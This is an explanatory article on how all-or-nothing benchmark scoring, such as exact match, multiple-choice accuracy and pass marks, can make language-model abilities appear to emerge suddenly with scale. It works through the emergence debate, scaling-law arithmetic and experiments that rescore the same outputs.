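# How all-or-nothing benchmark scoring creates the appearance of sudden capability jumps

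## Benchmarks, scores and the claim of sudden jumps

A benchmark for a language model is a set of problems together with a rule for marking the answers. The problems and the rule are separate choices, which is easy to forget when reports give only a final percentage. For example, the right answer to 5,264 + 3,143 is 8,407. Suppose a model fails to carry the 1 from the tens column and writes 8,307. Exact match scores an answer 1 if all of it equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so this answer gets 0. A rule that marks each digit separately gives it 0.75, since three of the four digits are right.

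Now take five imaginary models, each a little better at addition than the one before:

| Answer to 5,264 + 3,143 | Exact match | Share of digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,962 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,962 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8,452 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8,307 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 8,407 | 1 | 1 |

The same answers look like steady progress in the digit column, but in the exact-match column four models appear unable to add and a fifth appears able to. Many benchmarks use all-or-nothing rules such as exact match, and their results are a large part of the case that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. Since 2022, researchers have argued over how much of that suddenness comes from the scoring.

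Scoring by digit doesn't measure skill directly either. If a model shifts one of the two numbers a column to the left before adding, it makes one mistake but gets most of the digits wrong. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found both carrying and alignment errors in models from 2025. A missed or needless carry usually left the answer close to the true sum, while a misaligned number usually left it far off. Digit scores still register some improvements that exact match cannot.

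### Tokens, loss and scale

A language model produces text in units called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or digits. Models split numbers into tokens differently. According to Bie and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, with any left over at the end, so 8407 becomes "840" and "7". Google's Gemma 3 treats each digit as a separate token. The missed carry above therefore makes one token in four wrong for Gemma 3 and one in two for GPT-5. The grouping also seems to affect the arithmetic, since GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate on long sums when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

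Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each correct token, averaged over the text, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the correct token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Loss can fall even when the answers stay wrong. If the probability a model gives the correct digit rises from 0.01 to 0.1, its loss on that digit falls from 4.6 to 2.3, but it will still get the digit wrong most of the time.

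Claims about growth rest on comparisons within a family, meaning models that one developer built and trained alike and that differ mainly in size or training compute. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, is the most discussed family. It has eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), each trained on 300 billion tokens. "Scale" can mean the parameter count or the number of computing operations used in training. The two rise together in GPT-3, but they don't always. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and its Gopher has 280 billion, but both took about the same compute to train because Chinchilla was trained on roughly four times as much text.

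Loss falls with scale in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss on unseen text follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, as long as the other factors are not the bottleneck. For compute C, a common form is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A is a constant and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. The exponents are small. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that excess would take about a million times the compute. Such relationships go by the name of scaling laws, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them as local empirical patterns whose slope can differ between settings, and not as a theorem.

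Charts of performance against scale nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the scale by the same factor. This spreads the models out, whereas on an ordinary axis seven of the eight GPT-3 models would crowd into the leftmost 8% of the chart. But it also makes the gap between the two largest models look modest. The 175-billion-parameter model used nearly fourteen times as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter one, and there is no model in between. A line that rises steeply across that gap shows a large change over a very large increase in compute, and the GPT-3 models provide no evidence about the shape of the curve between those two points.

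### The 2022 definition and its arithmetic example

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases where performance on a particular task apparently did not improve as smoothly as loss. The paper called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". It looked for scores that stay near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then climb well above it. Random guessing scores 25% on four-option questions and practically zero on sums.

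Many of their cases come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks for language models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BIG-Bench as a key early investigation of the phenomenon. The tasks include arithmetic, unscrambling words, transcribing from the phonetic alphabet and answering questions in Persian. Some require a written answer, which a program compares with a reference, and others are multiple choice. Wei and colleagues went through 210 of the tasks by hand and sorted most of them into those on which performance improved smoothly, those that looked emergent and those on which every model was still guessing. About 40 fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few examples to give a clear curve. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement, and two of them had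 to agree before a task was labelled emergent.

Their arithmetic example is the one later work returns to. This BIG-Bench task covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers, and the prompt contains two solved examples before the real question. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² training operations. Scores for LaMDA, a family of conversational models from Google, followed the same pattern, rising at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations.

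The two thresholds differ even when measured by training compute. A 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model used almost exactly as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, but it was still below the scale at which LaMDA's scores took off. So the threshold cannot depend on the task alone. Wei and colleagues make the same point, citing 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat guessing while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, despite having more parameters and more training compute. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons, including the way PaLM splits numbers into digits.

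*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported a "significant jump" in arithmetic from the 13-billion-parameter model to the largest one, which got 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) gave more of the three-digit results: less than 1% for every model under 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. It compared the curve to a hockey stick. That is a fair description of the curve, but the 13-billion-parameter model could evidently do some of the task, because a system with no ability to add three-digit numbers would almost never get the right answer by luck.

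### How well current models do arithmetic

These results no longer describe what language models can do. By 2025, accuracy depended heavily on whether a model could work through the problem in writing before it answered. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications and 98.4% of additions right with its reasoning at the maximum setting, but 14.2% and 76.6% at the minimum. An answer counted as correct only if its first 15 significant digits matched exactly. Bie and colleagues told several models of that year to write just the answer, and gave them 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models were already making a fair number of mistakes at 20 digits.

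The best models of late 2026 do far better when they can reason at length. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 problems: sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The set-up lists no calculator or code tool for them. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three solved every product and every sum of up to 100 digits, missing only sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Each model had one attempt at each of 20 problems per length, so the difference between 217 and 216 is too small to be meaningful. The comparison also comes from the maker of a rival system, which solved all 220. Still, these models now reliably solve sums far longer than the three-digit ones that once marked a threshold.

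Even here, exact match hides differences between failures. The seven wrong sums from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 0, though they differed from the correct sums in as few as 1 digit and as many as 637. Of Gemini 4 Argon's 11 failures on thousand-digit sums, 8 happened because the model reached its limit of 32,768 tokens. Those also scored 0, although running out of tokens is different from being unable to add.

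### Sharpness and unpredictability

The phrase "sudden jump" contains two claims, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) distinguished in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the Stanford paper that called emergence a product of the chosen metric. The first is sharpness, which means that performance rises from almost nothing to a substantial level over a short range of scale. The second is unpredictability, which means that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models where that range would be.

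Suddenness and unpredictability can occur separately. If a runner takes a second off her mile every week, she will one day break four minutes in a single race, and anyone with her training log could have predicted the week. A benchmark score might instead rise slowly over many models, yet no one could tell from the smaller models' results how high it will go or when it will level off.

Sharpness and unpredictability are separate claims that need different evidence. Showing that the same answers improve gradually under another score counts against sharpness but doesn't settle whether the jump was unpredictable. To show that it was predictable, someone has to correctly forecast the large model's score on the original test by looking only at small models. Unpredictability is also the more worrying claim for anyone deciding whether a larger model will be safe to train or release, and it was prominent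 from the start. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a summary for general readers, Wei and his co-author Rishi Bommasani described the lack of predictability from smaller models as critical. Ganguli and colleagues used weather to explain how overall progress can be smooth while single tasks are surprising, since daily weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

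### Who first suspected the scoring

"Beyond the Imitation Game", the paper that introduced BIG-Bench, had raised doubts about the metrics by 2022, before critics of emergence took them up. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", the paper that made emergent abilities famous, credited it with the point. In that second paper, Wei and colleagues wrote that using exact match to score long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They thought the same might be true of problems with several steps, where a model gets no credit for a solution that is right except at the end.

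They also plotted loss next to the usual score for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA appeared to jump. On all six, loss fell as the models grew, even where the score was flat. On the tasks that called for a written answer, models with up to about 27 billion parameters had error rates near 100%, but the larger ones among them gave the correct answers more probability. This is quite strong evidence that a score stuck near zero can conceal real improvement, at least in this one model family.

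Wei and colleagues nevertheless regarded scoring as an incomplete explanation. They tried several scores that give partial credit for overlap with the reference text, and the jumps remained on all three tasks they examined. This evidence is weaker where the answer is a number, because some of those scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compare whole words, so a sum with one wrong digit may earn no more than a wild guess. Wei and colleagues also pointed out that classification tasks show jumps, even though picking an option leaves no long answer in which small errors could compound. That is a fair objection to the idea that compounding explains all the jumps, but it does not rule out all-or-nothing scoring as a cause, because a choice between options is also scored 1 or 0.

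Two of their observations are harder to dismiss. The falling loss helped explain why the ordinary score stayed flat at first, but it did not help them predict the scale at which that score would start to rise sharply. And on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent at about the scale where the score began to rise. Loss has no pass mark, so if the bend is real, and not an accident of a few points in one model family, the models' underlying improvement also sped up on those tasks.

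## Why answers that must be right in every part seem to improve suddenly

Exact match gives a five-digit answer no credit if any digit is wrong. If a language model gets each digit right 80% of the time, it will get all five right only about a third of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues based much of their case against emergence on this multiplication of probabilities. Their argument has a limit that they don't mention, which is that longer answers delay the rise in a score but do not make it steeper on the usual logarithmic axis.

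### From loss to exact match

Suppose that within one family of models, the loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss per token = (c/N)^b

Here b sets how fast the loss falls, and c is the size at which the loss equals 1. Scaling laws for ordinary text include a floor below which the loss cannot fall, because prose usually allows several plausible next words. The formula leaves out this floor, which seems reasonable for arithmetic, since a sum has one right answer and a perfect model could be certain of every digit. Schaeffer and colleagues offer the power law as an illustration and do not insist on its exact form.

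Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, the per-token accuracy p is

p = exp(−(c/N)^b)

Now let L be the number of tokens in the answer. If a mistake in one token makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the probability of getting them all right is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L · (c/N)^b)

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). This is roughly the token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. The match is only rough because an answer can also have missing or surplus tokens. (Readers who check the paper's appendix will find L(1 − ε) there, with ε as the error rate. That is a slip, since it would give a perfect model the worst possible distance. The main text has the right formula.)

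A few values show how differently the two scores respond to the same improvement:

| Per-token accuracy p | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Exact match rises most after the model has already stopped making most of its mistakes. On a ten-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the expected number of mistakes from five to two, but exact match only reaches 11%. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one more expected mistake, yet exact match rises from 35% to 90%.

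The same effect occurs outside language. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* shows this with biased coins. The more coins that must all land heads, the more abruptly the chance of success rises as each coin's bias toward heads increases. For a one-token answer, exact match rises from 10% to 90% as per-token accuracy p rises from 0.1 to 0.9. For ten tokens, the same rise happens between about 0.79 and 0.99, and for a hundred tokens between 0.977 and 0.999.

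### Longer answers shift the rise without steepening it

Charts of emergence do not have p on the horizontal axis, however. They have model size or training compute, on a logarithmic scale, and there the length of the answer has a different effect. The exponent in the exact-match formula can be rearranged:

L · (c/N)^b = (c · L^(1/b) / N)^b

Under the formula, a model's chance of getting all L tokens right equals the chance that a model L^(1/b) times smaller gets a single token right. On a logarithmic axis, the curve for L tokens therefore has the same shape as the curve for one token, but is shifted right by ln(L)/b. Schaeffer and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, though it follows algebraically from the formula. They write that a sharp and unpredictable ability appears "on longer sequences", which is true of what a chart would show over a limited range of model sizes.

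The shift can be very large. If b is 0.3, doubling the length of the answer moves the curve by a factor of ten in model size, and a ten-token answer needs a model about 2,150 times larger than a one-token answer does for the same score. The next table uses b = 0.3, sets c at one million parameters for the sake of example, and gives exact match at four of the sizes in the GPT-3 family:

| Parameters | 1 token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
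|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 79% | 10% | below 0.01% |
| 1.3 billion | 89% | 31% | below 0.01% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 175 billion | 97% | 77% | 7% |

The three columns show different parts of the same curve. From these four models alone, the one-token task looks nearly solved from the start, the ten-token task seems to improve steadily, and the hundred-token task seems beyond all but the largest model. The hundred-token column looks like the beginning of an emergent ability because the curve's long, flat stretch near zero happens to fall within the range of model sizes shown. With one-token answers, that stretch would fall among models so small that nobody would think of testing them.

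The curve itself is known as a Gompertz curve. *EdgeBench* (2026), which compares several S-shaped curves as descriptions of learning over time, gives its rate of growth. In the present notation, if y is the exact-match score, the slope against ln N is

b · y · ln(1/y)

The slope depends on b and the score already reached, y, but not on the length L. The slope is greatest when y is about 0.37, where the score rises at a rate of roughly 85 times b points per tenfold increase in size, or 25 points if b = 0.3.

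The exact result depends on the power law. Suppose instead that p followed a logistic curve against log N, another common choice for scores that level off at both ends. Requiring ten correct tokens would then narrow the all-or-nothing score's climb from 10% to 90% by about a quarter, and no length would narrow it by more than about 30%. The two curves would be hard to tell apart with only a handful of models, since *EdgeBench* found that its candidate S-curves fitted almost equally well. With either curve, length changes the position of the rise far more than its steepness.

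### What the steepest jumps would require

The formula therefore limits how much of a jump answer length can explain. For accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss per token must fall 22-fold, whatever the answer's length. This requires model size to grow by about 1.34/b factors of ten. With b = 0.3, that is about 4.5 factors of ten, or from one billion parameters to nearly thirty trillion. For the same rise to happen within a single factor of ten, b would have to be about 1.3.

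GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion, a gain of 72 points. With b = 0.3, exact match could rise by at most 28 points between models of those two sizes, wherever they fell on the curve. A rise from 8% to 80% requires a b of about 0.93, which means that the loss on the answers fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. Loss on ordinary text falls much more slowly, with exponents much closer to the 0.05 used earlier as an example.

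If the formula is right, scoring explains the flat part of this curve much better than the steep part. An exponent of 0.93 reproduces the near-zero scores of the smaller models. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters, it predicts a score of about 0.002%, which an ordinary test could not distinguish from zero. But it also implies that the models' grasp of three-digit sums improved very quickly between the two largest sizes. That rapid improvement does not follow from a smooth scaling law for text in general, and it would be a notable fact about arithmetic even with digit-by-digit scoring.

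The formula p^L assumes that the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has assigned. Developers can also set a model to always pick its most likely token. A digit then goes from always wrong to always right as soon as the correct token becomes the most likely one, which makes the improvement somewhat steeper than p^L implies.

Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) give the same curve as y = exp(−A·e^(−αx)) and describe how it can be "very discontinuous", apparently with A = 10,000 and α = 10. Answer length enters through A, which only shifts the curve sideways. The steepness depends entirely on α, which corresponds to b. If x is the natural logarithm of model size and α is 10, doubling the size cuts the loss about a thousandfold. The example is mathematically valid, but its loss falls far faster than in any scaling law for language.

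*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on Korean questions that take several steps to answer. Plotted against training compute, scores stayed near zero for most of the range, then rose sharply between two neighbouring models, EXAONE 3.5 32B and Qwen2.5 14B. The paper suggests that errors accumulating across the steps may be responsible, partly because the last step in one group of questions is a simple division, which is unlikely to be an emergent skill. Accumulated errors are a good explanation for the scores near zero but a poor one for the jump between neighbouring models. Since the models come from different developers, differences in data and design could well have caused the jump.

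### The same GPT-3 answers scored two ways

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the arithmetic results that had made emergence famous. They used the four models from the GPT-3 line that OpenAI's public interface offered in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. By then the line included InstructGPT, a version further trained to follow instructions. The researchers had the models multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo described the idea behind the second measure as asking how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third.

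The experiment is persuasive because it keeps the outputs fixed. A new prompt or set of questions might change what the models do, but here the charts differ only in how the answers are scored. On answers of four or five digits, exact match stayed close to zero for the smaller models, then rose steeply for the larger ones. Edit distance improved with each increase in model size on both tasks.

The researchers' formulas also predict how scores change as the answer gets longer. With each extra digit, exact match should shrink by roughly the same factor, and edit distance should grow by roughly the same amount. Both predictions held approximately for targets of one to five digits. This is a better test of the explanation than the smoothness of a line, because the predicted pattern could have failed to appear. With larger test sets, the researchers also found that the smaller models' exact-match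 scores were above zero, as p^L implies.

The evidence has gaps, though. With only four models, the claim that improvement is "smooth" rests on three line segments, and the last spans a 26-fold increase in model size. The four did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where GPT-3's arithmetic score had originally begun to climb. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not estimate b from the data. They compared their curves with the GPT-3 results by eye and called the agreement qualitative. It is quite possible for edit distance to fall at every step and still fall much faster between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters than the trend among the smaller models would suggest.

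The formula also gives a less obvious reason why the edit-distance chart looks gentler. Dividing the expected number of wrong tokens by L and subtracting the result from 1 gives p, the exact-match score for a single token. On a logarithmic axis, the curve for p has the same shape as the curve for L tokens but lies further to the left. With b = 0.3 and L = 5, the single-token curve reaches any given height in models about 200 times smaller than the five-token curve does. Changing the metric therefore keeps the shape of the climb but makes its earlier part, where exact-match scores are too low to see, visible in the range of sizes tested.

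### Making a jump in image recognition

If all-or-nothing scoring can create the appearance of a sudden jump, it should be possible to produce one where nobody has reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with vision models because, as far as they knew, no one had observed abrupt gains in larger vision models. In two of their demonstrations, a model gets credit only if several answers are all right.

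One experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a family of small image-recognition networks, with roughly ten thousand to a few hundred thousand parameters, and the share of digits they recognised rose smoothly with size. The researchers then changed the scoring so that a network earned 1 if it recognised every image in a group of K and 0 if it missed any. The paper's text describes groups of one to five, but its published curves are for groups of six, eight and ten. Under this rule the same networks seemed to acquire an ability suddenly, particularly when the chart included only a few sizes. For example, networks that recognise 70%, 90% and 98% of single digits would get all the digits in a group of ten right about 3%, 35% and 82% of the time.

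The other demonstration is closer to language models because it used transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. The researchers trained them on sequences of images and their labels from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with the size of the network. When credit required getting all three characters in a set of three right, performance stayed low and then rose steeply.

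The MNIST result was never really in doubt, because if ten images are drawn at random, a network's chance of recognising all of them is exactly its accuracy to the power of ten, with no further assumption needed. The experiment proves that a scoring rule can create the appearance of a jump, but not that one did so in any particular case with language models. In their preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they more cautiously call it possibly responsible for some of them.

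A critic could also reply that the groups of images are artificial, because nobody needs ten unrelated digits recognised together. The digits of a sum do belong together, and a bank balance with one wrong digit is wrong. Windows on Theory argues on similar grounds that some emergent abilities are real. Many useful tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, consist of steps that must all succeed, and one bad step can make later ones go wrong. The all-or-nothing requirement is part of such tasks, so the model's usefulness may jump even though none of its component skills did, and p^L describes that jump correctly.

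### When errors are not independent

The formula p^L assumes that errors in different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "the independence assumption is not true", and in an appendix they call a constant error rate per token "empirically false". They keep the formula because its results resemble the published jumps. Whether that is good enough depends on how the errors are correlated.

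For a single question, multiplying probabilities needs no assumption. The chance that a model writes 8407 digit by digit is the chance of the 8, times the chance of the 4 given the 8, and so on. The calculation becomes approximate when we replace these different probabilities with one average p for every position in an answer and every question in a test.

Accuracy can differ greatly between positions in an answer. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) tested two Llama 2 models on 592 × 392. Both predicted the first digit of the product, 232,064, correctly and confidently, even though it depends on most of the calculation. The last digit needs only 2 × 2, yet according to the paper's full title, such models hardly do easy tasks like this. Uneven accuracy makes the exact-match score lower than the average suggests. If a model gets three digits right 99% of the time and a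 fourth only 30% of the time, its average accuracy is about 82%. Raising that to the fourth power gives 45%, but the true chance of a perfect answer is 29%.

Differences between questions have the opposite effect. Suppose half of the ten-token answers on a test are easy, with p = 0.99, and half are hard, with p = 0.81. The average is 0.9, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of 35%. The real score would be 51%, because the mistakes are concentrated in the hard answers and most of the easy ones have none. If a model got every token right on 90% of questions and every token wrong on the rest, exact match would be 90%, the same as p, and all-or-nothing scoring would cause no distortion. If it instead made exactly one mistake in every answer, it would score zero. In all these cases the average answer has one wrong token out of ten, so the average number of errors is not enough to tell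 whether the exact-match score is 0% or 90%.

A mixture of easy and hard questions makes the steepest jumps harder to explain. If every question follows a curve with the same b but starts to rise at a different model size, the average over the test can never be steeper than a single question's curve at its steepest point. It will usually be flatter, because the curves are not all steepest at the same size.

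Measurements on current models give some support to the assumption that errors are independent, but only for certain mistakes. Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors concentrate in columns where the digits add up to 9 or 10, just below or just at the point where a carry is needed. Roughly a fifth of columns are like this. The researchers assumed that each of these columns had the same independent chance of error, and looked at sums containing exactly 15 of them, which were typically about 75 digits long. They set the chance of error to match each model's overall failure rate, so they tested the assumption by predicting where in the answer the first mistake would fall. The predicted and observed positions often agreed closely, most of all for Gemma 3, but several models made errors less often than predicted at the last of these columns.

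Something like p^L therefore holds for carrying errors, provided that L counts only the risky columns and not all the digits. But the comparison left out misaligned numbers, where one slip spoils most of the answer, and these accounted for most of the mistakes by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue for a similar correction in language generally in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They separate a small number of "key" tokens, perhaps 5% to 10% of a text, from a large majority that the context makes nearly certain. Their paper synthesizes other people's findings, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark. Exact-match scoring also weakens the argument, because a slip that would be harmless in an essay still makes the whole answer wrong.

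The most direct test suggests that errors are not independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, covering eight repetitive tasks such as addition, multiplication and reversing a list. They found that a formula of the p^L kind "does not fit the empirical data well". Accuracy stayed close to 100% as the tasks grew longer, then began to fall. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up over the text and cause an error when the total crosses a threshold. On this account, the mistakes are related because the model uses the same slightly faulty settings throughout. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports another kind of dependence: on a far longer task, particular steps had much higher error rates than the average.

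Raju and Netrapalli's formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and q, which they interpret as the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. The formula fitted most of their results well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. They suspect that this model switches methods as the numbers get longer, because the formula fitted once they made the model follow a prescribed procedure.

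Under this formula too, the length of a task mainly changes where the rise occurs. Length and noise enter only through the product of r and the length squared, so if larger models have less noise and q stays the same, a longer task requires a model with less noise to reach the same accuracy. The steepness of the rise depends on q. On a task that chained together simple multiplications and additions, the best fit for Gemini 2.5 Flash had q at about 14. At that value, accuracy on a task of fixed length rises from 10% to 90% when r falls by a factor of only 2.7. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, q was about 1, and the same rise would require r to fall by a factor of more than 100.

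Related errors could therefore produce a steeper jump than independent ones if q is large enough. When the accumulated noise drops below the threshold, the model also starts getting individual tokens right. A digit-by-digit score would show much of the same rise, so this jump would not be an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring. The three models in the study come from two developers and do not form a family that differs mainly in size, so the results don't show how r and q change with scale.

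## How multiple-choice grading and pass marks turn small gains into leaps

Wei and colleagues pointed out that errors compounding over a long answer can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain even when a model makes only a one-step prediction. All-or-nothing scoring can still produce these jumps, because multiple-choice accuracy is 1 if the model ranks the correct option highest and 0 otherwise. A small increase in the correct option's probability therefore changes the score only if it moves that option into first place.

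Take a question with two options. One model gives the right option a probability of 0.48 and a slightly larger model gives it 0.52, so accuracy on this question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the wrong one:

- smaller model: (1 − 0.48)² + (0 − 0.52)² = 0.54
- larger model: (1 − 0.52)² + (0 − 0.48)² = 0.46

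Lower Brier scores are better, and they run from 0 for complete confidence in the right option to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong one. (Some researchers count only one of the two terms, which halves the score.) Accuracy also stays the same during much larger improvements that don't cross the cut-off. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.05 to 0.48, the Brier score falls from 1.8 to 0.54 and accuracy stays at 0.

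### When a whole test leaps

A test's average score jumps only if many of its questions cross the cut-off at about the same scale. In *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?* (Communications of the ACM), Rylan Schaeffer illustrates pass marks with 100 basketball players who each take 100 three-point shots. If passing requires 90 baskets, and one player passes while the rest fall just short, the pass rate is 1% even though the players average about 88 baskets.

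His example works because the players' scores are so similar. If the other 99 players all made 88 baskets, two more each would raise the pass rate from 1% to 100%. If the players' totals were spread evenly from 0 to 99, two more each would raise it only from 10% to 12%. The rise is much larger in the first case because nearly everyone starts just below the pass mark.

*From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general form. If Z is some continuous measure of how well a model of scale s handles a question, and τ is the cut-off, the reported score is

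accuracy at scale s = P(Z > τ)

For multiple choice, Z could be the log-probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong option, with τ = 0. If Z rises linearly with the logarithm of scale, the score on one question jumps from 0 to 1 when Z passes 0. A test score averages many of these jumps, each at its own scale.

Suppose the model sizes at which the questions flip from wrong to right follow a bell curve on the logarithmic axis, centred on 10 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of w factors of ten. Accuracy at N parameters is then

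Φ((log₁₀ N − 10) / w)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Three values of w give very different charts:

| Parameters | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| 3.2 billion | 0% | 16% | 37% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 100% | 84% | 63% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 98% | 75% |

Every column uses the same all-or-nothing rule, but only the one whose questions are nearly equal in difficulty shows a leap. Scores rise from 10% to 90% over about 2.6 times w factors of ten, so w must be below about 0.4 for that rise to fit within one factor of ten. w can be this small because the questions are very similar in difficulty, or because the models improve so fast with scale that they start answering even quite different questions correctly at similar scales.

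The table leaves out guessing. A weak model gets about half of all two-option questions right by luck. This makes the flat part of an emergence curve harder to explain. If the model's preferences on many questions are close to the 50–50 cut-off, even a little real knowledge should change some of its answers from wrong to right. Accuracy should then rise gradually from early on instead of staying at chance.

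It can stay at chance if the model has a habit that affects every question. Imagine a family whose models lean towards option A whatever the question, on a test where A and B are each right half the time:

| Model | Probability of right answer when it is A | When it is B | Accuracy | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.52 |
| Medium | 0.68 | 0.49 | 50% | 0.36 |
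| Large | 0.70 | 0.51 | 100% | 0.33 |

Most of the improvement happens between the small and medium models, but accuracy stays flat there. A tiny further gain then doubles accuracy, because every question whose answer is B crosses the cut-off at the same point. Real questions would never be this uniform, but the example shows how a shared bias could produce both the flat stretch and the leap.

Educational testing has a well-developed theory of such curves, called item response theory. A common version gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

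1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The formula gives the probability that the test-taker's ability plus random noise exceeds the question's difficulty, so it is a special case of P(Z > τ). Versions for multiple choice add a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses. A person might answer the same question differently on different days, which smooths the curve for a single question. A language model that always picks its top-ranked option gives the same answer to the same prompt, so its curve for each question jumps in a single step, and any smoothness in the test's curve comes from differences between questions.

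Differences between questions can also hide progress. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, an average can look stagnant and then rise suddenly if a model gets worse at easy questions while it improves at hard ones. Suppose five successively larger models score 60%, 50%, 40%, 60% and 80% on the easy half of a test, and 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on the hard half. Their overall scores are 35%, 35%, 35%, 50% and 65%. An ability seems to appear with the fourth model, although scores on the hard half rose by ten points every time. Averaging causes the flat stretch here, and it would look the same if these percentages came from partial-credit marking.

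### A cut-off that creates a jump in image reconstruction

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a cut-off to create an artificial jump. They trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then try to redraw it, on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. They made the networks larger by adding units to their single hidden layer. The average squared error of the redrawn images fell smoothly as the networks grew.

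The researchers then defined a new score, the share of test images with a squared error below a cut-off c. With c at 0.003 or 0.004, the same networks appeared to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. The paper sets the resulting curve beside a published one for a BIG-Bench task about the periodic table, and the two look alike.

In the experiments with handwritten characters, credit depended on getting several answers right at once. Here the rule judges each image separately, so no probabilities multiply and the jump comes from the cut-off alone. But the effect appears only for, in the paper's words, "particular choices of c". If every network could meet the cut-off, or none could, the line would be flat. The share rises steeply only where the errors on many images fall below c over a short range of network sizes.

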